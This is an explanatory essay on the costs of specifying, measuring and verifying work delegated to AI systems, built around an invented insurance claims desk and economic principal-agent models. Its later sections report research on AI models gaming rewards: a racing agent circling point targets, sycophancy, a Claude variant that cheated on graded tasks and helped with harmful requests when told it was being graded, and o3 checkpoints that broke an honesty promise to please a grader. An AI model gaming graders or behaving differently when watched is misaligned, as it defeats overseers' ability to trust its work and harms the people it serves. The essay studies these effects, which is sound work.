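# The cost of specifying, measuring and verifying what a delegated AI system should do, and when it exceeds the benefit

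## Why delegating a task to an AI system has costs beyond the work itself

Organisations now hand whole tasks to AI systems, such as answering customers, writing software, screening applications and settling insurance claims. *Delegation* means letting an AI system carry out a task without a person deciding each step, and the *deployer* is the organisation that hands over the task and is responsible for the result. Even if the system costs very little to run, the deployer still has to specify what counts as good work, check whether the system is producing it, decide what to accept, and fix the arrangement when the specification proves wrong. Economists have studied similar costs between owners and managers for half a century, and much of their vocabulary applies here. The practical question is when these costs together exceed what delegation saves.

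### An invented claims desk

A hypothetical insurer hands its claims desk to an AI agent, a system that reads documents, consults databases and takes actions over many steps. The desk receives 100,000 claims a year, and each costs $30 for a human to handle and $1 for the agent (these figures are invented). A policyholder reports a burst pipe. Ninety seconds later, the agent has processed the photographs, the plumber's invoice and the policy, and has drafted a refusal because the policy excludes slow leaks and the invoice mentions corrosion.

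That decision cost about a dollar. Whether the insurer can send it is another matter, since good claims work involves at least the following:

- correct payment, meaning what the policy promises
- speed
- fraud detection, without treating honest customers as suspects
- lawful reasons for any refusal, in words the customer can follow
- equal treatment of customers whose claims are alike
- a decent tone, especially towards people who have just lost something
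- privacy

Each of these is a *performance dimension*, a way the work can be better or worse that the other dimensions do not fully determine. For example, a refusal can be fast but wrong, correct but based on a reason the law does not allow, or correct and lawful but still quote a neighbour's medical history. The number of dimensions, N, is seven here, though a claims manager would probably split several of them further.

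The insurer did not choose most of this list. Much of it comes from the *Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act* (1997), a model law that the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, wrote for states to adopt. The unfair practices it lists include refusing to pay without a reasonable investigation, failing to settle promptly and fairly once liability is reasonably clear, and denying a claim without a prompt and accurate explanation. An insurer that buys an AI system keeps these duties. Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus* reports that, in March 2026, the regulators held that existing insurance law applies whether a person, an algorithm or an outside vendor made the decision.

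Allianz, the German insurer, runs a system similar to the invented desk. Since July 2025 it has used seven AI agents in Australia on claims for food spoiled in a power cut, which rarely exceed 500 Australian dollars. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, the agents check the cover, the weather, the signs of fraud and the amount in under five minutes. Settlement still takes some hours or a day, and a claims professional makes every payout decision. Checking presumably doesn't account for all of that gap, since queues and payments also take time. For pet insurance in Germany, by contrast, Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of claims were processed fully automatically in 2025, with uncertain cases going to human experts. Both accounts come from the company and give times rather than costs, so they don't show what the checking is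 worth. They do show that an insurer with working agents still pays people to review the agents' output, and pays for more review on some products than on others.

### Specifying, measuring and verifying

Three activities are easy to run together here, partly because the same senior claims handler might do all of them in one afternoon.

*Specifying* is saying what the deployer wants. It produces an *objective*, which defines good work for the system and can take the form of instructions, a reward, a rubric, examples or a set of principles. For the burst pipe, somebody has to say what distinguishes a slow leak from a sudden one and how many extra hours of waiting a better fraud check would justify. The second question is harder because the claims, legal and customer-service departments may disagree.

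*Measuring* is estimating performance over many cases. The insurer might have a panel of experienced handlers decide 2,000 closed claims afresh, then compare their decisions with the system's to get a rate of agreement. Some dimensions exist only across many cases. For example, the insurer can't tell from a single file that customers in one district wait longer than customers in another. Often the deployer can measure only a *proxy*, a quantity that stands in for what it cares about, such as the number of complaints for fair treatment. If its evaluation measures K of the N dimensions, its *coverage* is K/N, so an insurer that tracks only payment accuracy, speed and fraud, out of seven dimensions, has coverage of three sevenths. A *partial metric* captures some dimensions of good work and misses others. A *contested metric* is one where the affected parties disagree about what it should measure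 or how much it should count. "Suspicious claims stopped" is likely to be contested, because stopping claims saves the insurer money but can delay payment to honest claimants.

*Verifying* means deciding whether to accept a particular refusal or a particular version of the agent. If the insurer measures the share of wrong refusals at 2%, it still does not know whether the burst-pipe refusal is one of them. A handler who carefully checks that one refusal learns almost nothing about the overall rate.

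Insurance regulation covers both single acts and patterns of conduct. Under the NAIC's model act, an insurer commits an improper practice if it acts flagrantly and in conscious disregard of the rules, or if it does so often enough to indicate a general business practice. A reviewer who reads one file at a time can miss such a pattern. This matters more for an AI agent than for a team of human handlers, because one agent may repeat the same mistake on every similar claim. The review itself also has to be measured. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes draft guidance under which examiners would consider whether an insurer's human reviewers have real authority to reverse a decision, whether they have the expertise to judge the tool, and whether override and escalation rates show that the review works.

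A clearly specified task can still be expensive to check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats verifiability as a property of the task, meaning how difficult and costly it is to validate the outcome. Mathematical proofs are at the easily verified end of the range and open-ended research is at the other. The framework lists subjectivity separately, as the extent to which success is a matter of preference. At the claims desk, software can check the arithmetic of a payment at almost no cost, but confirming that an investigation was reasonable is expensive, and judging whether the tone was decent is partly a matter of taste.

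### The net value of delegation

The costs fit into one line of accounting:

**net value = gross saving − specification cost − measurement cost − verification cost − redeployment cost − residual loss**

The gross saving is what the deployer no longer spends on people doing the work, less the cost of running the system. At the invented desk that is $29 a claim, or $2.9 million a year. The deductions are:

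- *Specification cost*: finding out, agreeing and stating what is wanted on each dimension and how the dimensions trade off.
- *Measurement cost*: building and running measures of performance over many cases, including monitoring in use.
- *Verification cost*: establishing that a particular output, or the system as a whole, is good enough to accept.
- *Redeployment cost*: changing the objective or the system after a fault, testing it again and returning it to use.
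- *Residual loss*: the harm or lost value that remains after all the specifying, measuring and checking that the deployer paid for.

An identity like this is true by definition, but people can still put the wrong figures into it. The easiest error is to count costs against the AI system that the human desk also had. Human handlers also need manuals, supervisors and auditors, and they also underpay people. Each deduction should therefore be the increase over what the human desk already cost. Some increases may be negative. For example, an agent that catches more fraud than the handlers did lowers the residual loss. People can also count the same mistake twice. If a reviewer catches the burst-pipe refusal and reverses it, the reviewer's time belongs under verification, and only the mistakes that get through belong under residual loss.

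It also matters which costs the deployer pays once and which it pays on every claim. Let *n* be the number of claims and *s* the gross saving on each. Let *m*, *v* and *l* be the measurement cost, verification cost and residual loss per claim, *F* the one-off cost of the first objective, the first tests and the first approval, and *R* the average cost of a revision, of which there are *k*. Then

**net value = n(s − m − v − l) − F − kR**

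The more claims the system handles, the less *F* adds to the cost of each. A hypothetical one-off outlay of $500,000 comes to $5 a claim across 100,000 claims and $50 across 10,000. Volume does not reduce *v*. If a person spends $6 worth of time checking each refusal, the hundred-thousandth costs as much to check as the first. If *m*, *v* and *l* together exceed *s*, every further claim increases the net loss. The need for revisions does not depend on volume either, since a court ruling, a new policy wording or an update to the underlying model can each force one however many claims there are.

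*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) formally models the costs that recur on each case. It considers workplaces where the AI system does the work but people remain responsible for it. In the model, the value of a task is the benefit of success times the probability of success, minus the loss from failure times the probability of failure, minus the costs of execution, verification, and redoing the work when a check finds an error. The paper often sets the AI system's own execution cost to zero.

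Their illustrative parameters, which are chosen for the example rather than estimated from data, show that delegation can leave an institution worse off even when the AI system's work is free. A worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. The institution gains 14 units from a success and loses 12 from a failure, a difference of 26 units. Unchecked delegation lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, which reduces the institution's expected payoff by 2.6 units per task. It saves at most 1.5 units of worker effort, so the institution ends up at least 1.1 units worse off. This result depends on the gap in accuracy. If the AI system were as reliable as the worker, unchecked delegation would be the better choice. The institution has to measure the gap to know which situation it is in.

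### Principals, agents and what they cost each other

The identity derives from *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), which defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service that involves delegating some authority to decide. The paper defines agency costs as the sum of the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on bonding (guarantees that it will not harm the principal, or will compensate if it does), and the residual loss, which is the value the principal loses because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would be best for the principal.

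Their monitoring term covered budget restrictions, pay policies and operating rules as well as observation, so it already included much of what is called specification above. They defined the residual loss as what remains when both sides have chosen their monitoring and bonding optimally, so some residual loss is consistent with good management. It can simply mean that the next dollar of checking would have saved less than a dollar. Bonding has no direct counterpart in an AI system, which has no money of its own to put at stake. A vendor's warranty is probably the nearest equivalent.

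Agency costs arise between managers and shareholders because managers have interests of their own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an AI agent's actions still diverge from what the principal wants, even without such interests, for other reasons. One is a specification gap. The principal cannot write the objective completely, and the agent optimises what the principal did write, so an agent told to resolve tickets quickly closes them unresolved. Another is an information gap, because the agent acts on sources the principal never sees and might have rejected.

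The vendor can also reintroduce ordinary self-interest. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) examines services that charge by the token, the unit of text a language model processes. The seller of such a service gains from long-winded output, needless deliberation on simple problems, and quietly substituting a cheaper model. The insurer then has to monitor both the software and the company behind it.

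*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that classic work on delegation assumes the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI systems. A deployer is unsure how capable the system is and how far its behaviour departs from what the deployer wants, and has to spend resources to find out. Tomašev and colleagues accept that, for high-consequence tasks, the overhead of rigorous monitoring and assurance could make human delegates cheaper.

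### Contracts that cannot cover everything

Writing a better objective for an AI system runs into a problem that economists and lawyers have studied in contracts. A *complete contingent contract* would specify what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world, and would align agent and principal perfectly, but nobody writes one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise looks complete, but the parties surely do not intend it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

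Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour in training, is incomplete in the same way as a contract. It may reflect what people value in the situations its designer considered but not in others. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and they match its causes to the reasons economists give for incomplete contracts. The first two columns of the table below follow their comparison, and the third applies it to the invented insurer.

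| Why contracts are incomplete | Counterpart in an AI objective | At the invented claims desk |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded rationality: the parties cannot think of every contingency | Designers cannot either, and side effects follow | Nobody foresaw a fire that began in a neighbour's charging scooter |
| Thinking and drafting cost money | Engineering and design cost money | The insurer writes rules for the 40 commonest claim types and leaves out 400 rare ones |
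| Non-contractibility: nobody can describe the term clearly or verify it for a court | Non-implementability: no known method teaches the system the wish | No score for kindness satisfies the complaints team |
| Planned renegotiation | Planned iteration on the reward | A rough fraud rule goes live, with a rewrite due in three months |
| Planned completion by a third party, such as a judge | Planned completion by a third party | The agent passes unclear exclusions to a senior handler |
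| Strategic behaviour: a party leaves a gap on purpose | Designers withhold information from the system on purpose; an advanced system might act to preserve its current reward | The insurer keeps postcodes from the agent so that it cannot treat districts differently |

Some entries in the table are deliberate choices rather than failures. The insurer could have spent another year on the fraud rule but chose to learn from live claims, which moved spending from specification to redeployment in the net-value identity. Having a senior handler settle unclear exclusions moves spending from specification to verification. Leaving a specification incomplete can be sensible if the deployer budgets for the cost where it reappears. Another risk, described in the contract literature, is that rewarding only what is easy to measure can draw effort away from everything else.

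The parallel has an obvious weakness, because human agents have interests of their own and bargain over terms, whereas a designer chooses what an AI system will pursue. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that the strategic reasons apply less neatly to AI, but they argue that a conflict of interest exists once training begins on a stated reward that differs from the true one, whatever the designer intended. That seems right to me as far as the costs go, since the deployer bears the loss from a gap in the objective whether or not the system has anything resembling a motive.

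Human contracts have the same gaps and mostly work anyway. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with a borrowed thought experiment in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase is later placed in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward covers only boxes. A human worker whose contract also covers only boxes will walk around the vase, because courts, customs and her own upbringing supply implied terms that the contract doesn't state. If she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose her job, get a bad name or feel ashamed.

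A rule such as "disturb as little as possible" would not replace all that. If the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, the vase does not matter unless it is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that alignment will require systems that can read and predict how a community would judge an action, rather than systems with one community's values built in. They offer this as a research agenda and do not test it.

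Their robot had no information except its reward. A present-day language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing and would very probably steer around the vase, so the example overstates the gap for a system like the claims agent, but a gap remains. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, apply the contract analogy to language models and note that rewards learned from human preferences reflect people's values only in the scenarios that designers or annotators provided. For example, a model may suggest an evening at a bar to someone in a region that prohibits alcohol, even if it has learned the norm there.

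AI agents are also harder to sanction than people. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that the identity and registration systems through which the law holds people and firms to account do not yet exist for AI agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds under-specification in both agency law and computer science, and warns against treating software agents as equivalent to human ones. If an AI claims agent ignores an implied term, the insurer is held responsible, whereas a human handler who did the same could lose her job.

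Suppose a claim at the invented desk mentions, on its second page, that the policyholder's son died in the fire. Most handlers would put the standard letter aside and telephone, though this isn't in any manual. The insurer gets that judgement when it hires a person. The agent may well have it too, but the insurer would have to test for it, in this situation and in many others that nobody has yet thought to write down.

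## What a performance dimension is, and what happens to those left out

The hypothetical claims desk has seven performance dimensions only because whoever listed them chose to stop there. The number matters because coverage is the fraction of those dimensions that an evaluation measures, and because the dimensions it leaves out often get worse while the system improves on the rest.

### Telling one dimension from two

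Two qualities of the work are separate dimensions if two pieces of work could match on one quality, and on everything else in the list, and still differ on the other in a way the deployer cares about. For example, "paid the right amount" and "gave a lawful reason" are separate because either can be true without the other. "Hours to settle" and "settled within a day" are not, because the first determines the second.

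Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, represent the quality of the work as a list of numbers, q₁ to q_N, one for each dimension. Its value to the deployer is the weighted sum w₁q₁ + … + w_N q_N, where every weight is positive. They examine what an AI system neglects when its evaluation covers only K of the N dimensions.

Dimensions are often correlated. The human handlers who pay correctly are probably also the ones who give lawful reasons, so an auditor of the human desk might only need to check payments. But that correlation reflects how people did the work, and an AI system may do it differently. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray rather than the features of the disease. Wang and Huang accept that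 effort spent on a measured dimension can also improve an unmeasured one, as when careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence. They argue that this reduces the neglect of unmeasured dimensions but does not end it, as long as at least one of them is imperfectly correlated with all the measured ones.

A correlation can also work against the deployer. In an experiment from *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers rewarded a small artificial policy only for the quality of its actions and tracked a trait that did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. It could not change if none of the available actions displayed it. So if the best-scoring claims decisions in training happen to be curt, the agent may become curt even though nobody rewarded curtness.

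Some qualities matter only in combination. Sometimes the way they fit together is a separate dimension. Suppose one tool correctly reads that a pipe burst in January and another correctly retrieves the current policy wording, but last year's wording still applied in January. The decision is wrong even though both tools worked correctly. In other cases the list of dimensions is complete, but adding up the scores gives the wrong value. A correct refusal with an unlawful explanation may be worth nothing to the insurer, however quickly it was sent. The value of the work is then closer to its score on the worst dimension than to the sum.

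The number of dimensions also depends on how finely someone divides them. The insurer measured three of seven, payment accuracy, speed and fraud, so its coverage was 43%. If a consultant splits "decent tone" into politeness, plain language and sympathy, N rises to nine and coverage falls to 33%. If a vendor instead splits payment accuracy into the right amount, the right payee and the right deductible, coverage rises to five ninths, or 56%. The agent and its evaluation are the same in all three cases. Wang and Huang reply that economists face the same problem when they define "goods", and that the paper's results only need K to be smaller than N. That is enough to show that some neglect exists, but it doesn't make coverage figures comparable between organisations.

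A deployer can avoid part of this problem by weighting each dimension by its value. If the three tracked dimensions account for 60% of what the insurer cares about (an invented figure), value-weighted coverage is 60% however finely anyone divides the dimensions. The insurer then has to agree on the weights, and doing so is part of the cost of stating the objective.

### How the count grows with tools

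An agent that can use several tools has more ways to go wrong than the tools have separately. Wang and Huang count at least one dimension for each tool (did the agent use it correctly?) and at least one for each pair of tools that interact (did the agent pass the right output from one to the other, in the right order?). With T tools there are T(T − 1)/2 pairs. If a share *a* of them interact, then

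**N ≥ T + a·T(T − 1)/2**

When *a* = 0.5, N is at least 5 + 5 = 10 for five tools, which make ten pairs. For twenty tools, which make 190 pairs, N is at least 20 + 95 = 115. Quadrupling the number of tools therefore raises the minimum number of dimensions more than elevenfold.

If each measured dimension costs at least some fixed amount to evaluate, K can't exceed the evaluation budget divided by that amount. N grows with the square of T, so if the budget grows more slowly than that, coverage (K/N) must tend to zero. Wang and Huang argue that budgets normally do grow more slowly, because connecting each new tool costs about the same, while testing it against all the existing tools costs more each time. They add that no deployed system has sustained quadratic spending on evaluation, but they offer no data on budgets.

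The weak point is the assumption that *a* stays constant as tools are added. Wang and Huang rule out *a* = 0 because, they argue, there would be no reason to combine tools that don't interact. But *a* could still shrink as tools are added, and software engineers divide systems into modules largely to make it shrink. For example, a payment module that accepts only an approved amount and an account number does not interact directly with the photograph reader. The table below compares a constant *a* with a shrinking one for an invented evaluation team that builds two measures per tool. In the modular design, each tool exchanges work with exactly two others.

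| Tools | Measures (K) | N if half of all pairs interact | Coverage | N if each tool interacts with two others | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 40 | 115 | 35% | 40 | 100% |
| 100 | 200 | 2,575 | 8% | 200 | 100% |

The designs are indistinguishable at five tools, so a deployer could not tell from a small pilot which one it has. Language-model agents probably fall between them. Such an agent usually reads the results of all its tools in one running text, so a remark in a plumber's invoice could affect a later payment even if no engineer connected the two. Strict permissions can limit this but make the agent somewhat less flexible. The formula also leaves out faults that need three or more tools.

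Wang and Huang suggest giving the same model more and more tools and measuring its quality on dimensions that the evaluation leaves out, but they do not run this test. Until someone does, the decline in coverage follows from an assumption about design, which a deployer should check for its own system.

### Why unmeasured work loses effort

Economists have long had reasons to doubt that a system would perform as well as before on a dimension that is left out. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), modelled a worker who divides attention among several tasks. The employer sees a noisy measure of some of them and can pay a bonus on each measure. Attention to one task makes attention to the others more burdensome, so a bonus on a measured task raises effort on that task and draws effort away from the rest. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the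 smaller the best bonus on the measured one.

Sometimes the best bonus is zero, even when the employer can measure one task perfectly. This happens when another, unmeasured task is essential, the two tasks compete directly for the worker's attention, and the worker would put in reasonable effort on a flat salary. One example is the debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, where critics fear that teachers will drop curiosity and creative thinking in favour of what the test covers. A flat salary gives up some extra effort on test material to protect the teaching that the test doesn't measure.

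They also considered an employer who puts the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks in another, with weak ones. The insurer could likewise train one system hard on payment arithmetic and keep it away from decisions about whether a claims investigation was reasonable.

For an AI system, the strength of an incentive corresponds to how strongly training or selection optimises the score. A developer can weaken it by stopping training earlier, giving the score less influence, or using a measure only for monitoring. The argument carries over only if the system behaves tolerably without strong optimisation. A salaried teacher already knows how to teach, whereas a model may need training on scores to acquire the skill. But employers have a reason to keep bonuses small, since workers dislike uncertain pay, and nothing similar restrains a developer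 from optimising a score as hard as possible.

George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) explains why a measure that has tracked value in the past can still work badly. The actions that raise the measure must also raise the value. Claims with no complaint are mostly claims that somebody handled well, so the insurer's historical data would show a strong link between few complaints and fair treatment. But an agent could also cut complaints by making the complaints form hard to find, and the historical data would not show the effect of doing that.

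Wang and Huang present their central result as an instance of Holmström and Milgrom's. They add that developers can often directly inspect an AI system's reward model (the program that scores outputs in training) and so could predict before deployment which dimensions will suffer, whereas employers can rarely do this with people.

### How bad the neglect can get

In the multitask model, the employer loses something when a worker shifts effort. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when such a loss has no limit. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but gives a robot a proxy that depends on only J of them (J < L). Resources are limited, so at some point raising one attribute means lowering another. The robot keeps improving the proxy for as long as it can.

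If the process converges, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the process would not yet have converged.

This need not be a disaster, since the lowest possible level might be tolerable. The stronger theorem shows that the person's welfare eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold: pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns typically cause this. Each further gain on a rewarded attribute is worth less and takes more resources, which continue to come from the omitted attributes. Under these conditions a better optimiser does not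 help, because even the best way of increasing the proxy eventually makes the person worse off.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best the designer can do is 5 on each, a total of 20. If the proxy contains only revenue and engagement quality, those two reach about 7.1 each at the optimum and the other two fall to zero, for a total of about 14.1. The loss is finite because the limit is on squares, so the system gains nothing by pushing the neglected attributes below zero. They find that whichever two attributes the proxy contains, the total rises at first and later falls below its starting point, so a deployer who stopped watching after the early gains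 would miss the loss.

One of their two remedies is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute at its current level, so that any gain on the proxy would be a real gain. The robot would then have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed for it, which they call a difficult problem.

The other remedy is for the person to check the state of the world at regular intervals and give the robot a new proxy, made up of the attributes that matter most at that moment relative to the resources they require. This guarantees improvement for a while if the robot lowers an omitted attribute only to raise a rewarded one, changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts, and doesn't obstruct the person's updates. Without the first condition, which rules out wasting resources, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch the robot off immediately. Combining the two remedies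 leads to the best possible state, but requires the assumptions of both.

Regular updating requires the person to know, each time they choose a new proxy, how much every attribute currently matters, including those the present proxy omits. An insurer that follows this advice would still have to measure tone and equal treatment from time to time, and pay for a revision whenever the results changed. Updating reduces the residual loss but increases spending on measurement and redeployment.

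### A worked example with four dimensions

Wang and Huang model effort directly, which makes it possible to quantify the loss. In their model, an AI system divides a fixed budget of effort, such as computation, among the dimensions. The measured signal drives a share λ of its behaviour, and the remaining 1 − λ reflects the deployer's true objective. The system therefore acts as if a measured dimension had the weight λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is its weight in the reward and w its true weight. An unmeasured dimension has only the weight (1 − λ)w. The system need not actually calculate these weights.

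In this invented example, a system divides one unit of effort among four dimensions, two of which are measured. Quality on each dimension is the square root of the effort it gets, so returns diminish. All true weights and reward weights are 1. The measured signal drives 80% of the system's behaviour and the true weights drive the other 20%, so each measured dimension has an effective weight of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and each unmeasured one has 0.2. Given the square-root relationship, the system divides effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, which are 1, 1, 0.04 and 0.04. The squares add up to 2.08, so each measured dimension gets 1/2.08, or about 0.48, of the effort, and each unmeasured one gets about 0.02.

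An even split would have given each dimension 0.25 of the effort and a quality of 0.50, for a total of 2.00. The table shows this case and some variations.

| Case | Effort on each measured dimension | Effort on each other dimension | Total quality | Worst dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Two measured, signal drives 80% | 0.48 | 0.02 | 1.66 | 0.14 |
| Two measured, signal drives 50% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 0.32 |
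| Two measured, signal drives 20% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.99 | 0.44 |
| Two measured, signal drives 100% | 0.50 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Three measured, signal drives 80% | 0.33 | 0.01 | 1.84 | 0.11 |
| Three measured, signal drives 100% | 0.33 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 |

In the 80% case with two measures, total quality falls by 17%, but the deployer would see an improvement because quality on the two measured dimensions rises from 1.00 to 1.39. If the worst dimension decides the value of the work, as with the unlawful explanation, the value falls from 0.50 to 0.14, a loss of 72%. When the signal drives everything, the result is the recommender example on a smaller scale, since 1.41 out of 2 is the same proportion as 14.1 out of 20.

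A more capable system can make up for some of this. With about 44% more effort, the distorted system reaches a total of 2.00 again, but bringing its worst dimension back to 0.50 would take 13 times the original effort. So a deployer whose benefit depends on the total across dimensions may end up better off just by buying a better model, while one whose benefit depends on the worst dimension probably won't.

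Adding the third measure raises the total from 1.66 to 1.84 but lowers the one dimension still unmeasured from 0.14 to 0.11, because one more rewarded dimension now competes with it for effort. Measuring more dimensions therefore improves performance on average while reducing it on any still left out.

Wang and Huang use the model to define a *distortion index*, a dimension's effective weight divided by its true weight. In the example, it is 1 for the measured dimensions and 0.2 for the others. They use it to explain sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. If human raters can't easily tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing error, the reward gives satisfaction too much weight and the system produces too much of it. Long-winded answers have a similar explanation when scores rise with length.

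The index is useful for finding the dimensions most at risk, but the value 1 means less than the paper suggests. The paper states that a measured dimension gets more effort than is ideal only if its reward weight exceeds its true weight. In the example, the two weights are equal, yet the measured dimensions get nearly twice their ideal effort because effort shifts to them from the unmeasured ones. A deployer should compare the index across dimensions rather than against 1.

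Wang and Huang conclude that neglect becomes more severe without limit as tools multiply, but they prove only that incomplete coverage causes some loss, not that the loss always grows as coverage falls. In the square-root model, whether the loss grows depends on the reward weights. If each measured dimension keeps a weight of 1, total quality is 83% of the best possible at a coverage of one half and 75% at one sixth, but it recovers to 93% at one hundredth, because so few measured dimensions can draw away only a little of the effort. If the reward weights always add up to the full value of the task, total quality drops to 49% at one sixth and 12% at one hundredth. The second assumption seems more realistic for a system trained hard on whatever score is available.

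### Whether one overall score would do

A deployer might try to avoid counting dimensions by having a senior claims handler, or another AI model, read the whole file and give it one mark out of ten. That mark would reflect tone, law and arithmetic together.

Wang and Huang argue that a single score provides only one dimension of feedback (K = 1), however sophisticated the evaluator is. Reducing quality to one score discards most of the information about it, and the system can improve only in the direction that raises the score.

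A single score is enough to steer a system if it responds to every dimension in the right proportion. The deployer's own objective in the model is such a score, because it is a weighted sum of the dimensions, and a system that maximised it would divide its effort as the deployer wants. An evaluator's usefulness for steering therefore depends on how many dimensions it can detect and how well it weighs them, not on how many numbers it outputs.

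The objection is still weaker than it looks, because somebody has to establish that the mark does respond in this way. The senior handler reads one file at a time, so she would miss unequal treatment across files, and a confident, well-written refusal may impress her more than a correct one. To check how the mark responds, the insurer would have to vary one dimension at a time and see whether the mark changes, which means listing the dimensions after all. An overall mark also doesn't identify the cause of a decline. If the average falls from 7.8 to 7.4, the insurer knows that something got worse but not what. Software has a similar problem, since code can pass its tests and still not satisfy the people who maintain it.

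### Whether good norms make measures unnecessary

If an AI system already treats policyholders considerately because it learned good norms in training, the insurer may not need to measure tone. In the effort model, this means a smaller λ, the share of behaviour driven by the signal. With only two of the four dimensions measured, the loss is 17% when λ is 80%, 5% when it is 50%, and under 1% when it is 20%.

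There is evidence that good behaviour can spread beyond the cases a developer trains on. OpenAI researchers added a small share of realistic conversations to a model's training to develop traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for human well-being. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved results outside health, including on tests of deception. This is more improvement than one would expect if every dimension needed its own measure.

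Bad behaviour can also spread in ways that matter to a deployer. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on how AI systems extend what they learn, describes how researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of the company's Claude model on the worst training tasks they could find. This version cheated on graded tasks. On alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to help with requests like that by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

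So a model may have good norms but apply them only in some settings. A claims agent whose instructions mention that a quality team scores every decision might treat the job as a graded task. To find out, the insurer would have to test the agent with and without that mention. Absorbed norms reduce the number of measures a deployer needs to steer the system, but the deployer still needs enough measures to check whether the norms hold in its own setting. Absorbed norms also can't settle choices specific to the insurer, such as how to trade speed against fraud detection.

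Wang and Huang argue that better norms and better coverage are complements, so progress on one makes progress on the other more valuable, but the table only partly supports this. A third measure adds 0.17 to total quality when the signal drives 80% of behaviour. When the signal drives only 20%, further measures can add at most 0.01, however many there are. Norms and coverage then look more like substitutes, and a deployer with a very well-behaved model could reasonably spend less on coverage.

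### Whether more measures teach the system to please the grader

Another objection is that adding measures may change what the system is trying to do. Much training now uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score from an automated *grader*. A model might learn to do the work well, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. The two look the same whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

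Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell whether a model follows the preferences of its grader or those of its users or the company's leadership, by changing what the model believes each party wants. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, in which the grader prefers one way of writing code and the users or leadership prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. The difference in behaviour between the copies indicates whose preference the model follows. They used opposed preferences because, in an earlier version that described only one party's taste, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. To check the method, they trained models to please a known party, and the method correctly identified that party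 on short programming tasks.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its choices between other parties changed comparatively little. In one test, the model could finish its task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. An open model trained to cheat on tests was far more sensitive to the grader than the unmodified model. Its average shift was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

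These effects are large, but they come from particular models. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, which were mostly coding, and a commercial model would normally also have had safety training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the finding on Olmo 3 during a training course and did not see the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but the failed replication suggests that it doesn't always do so.

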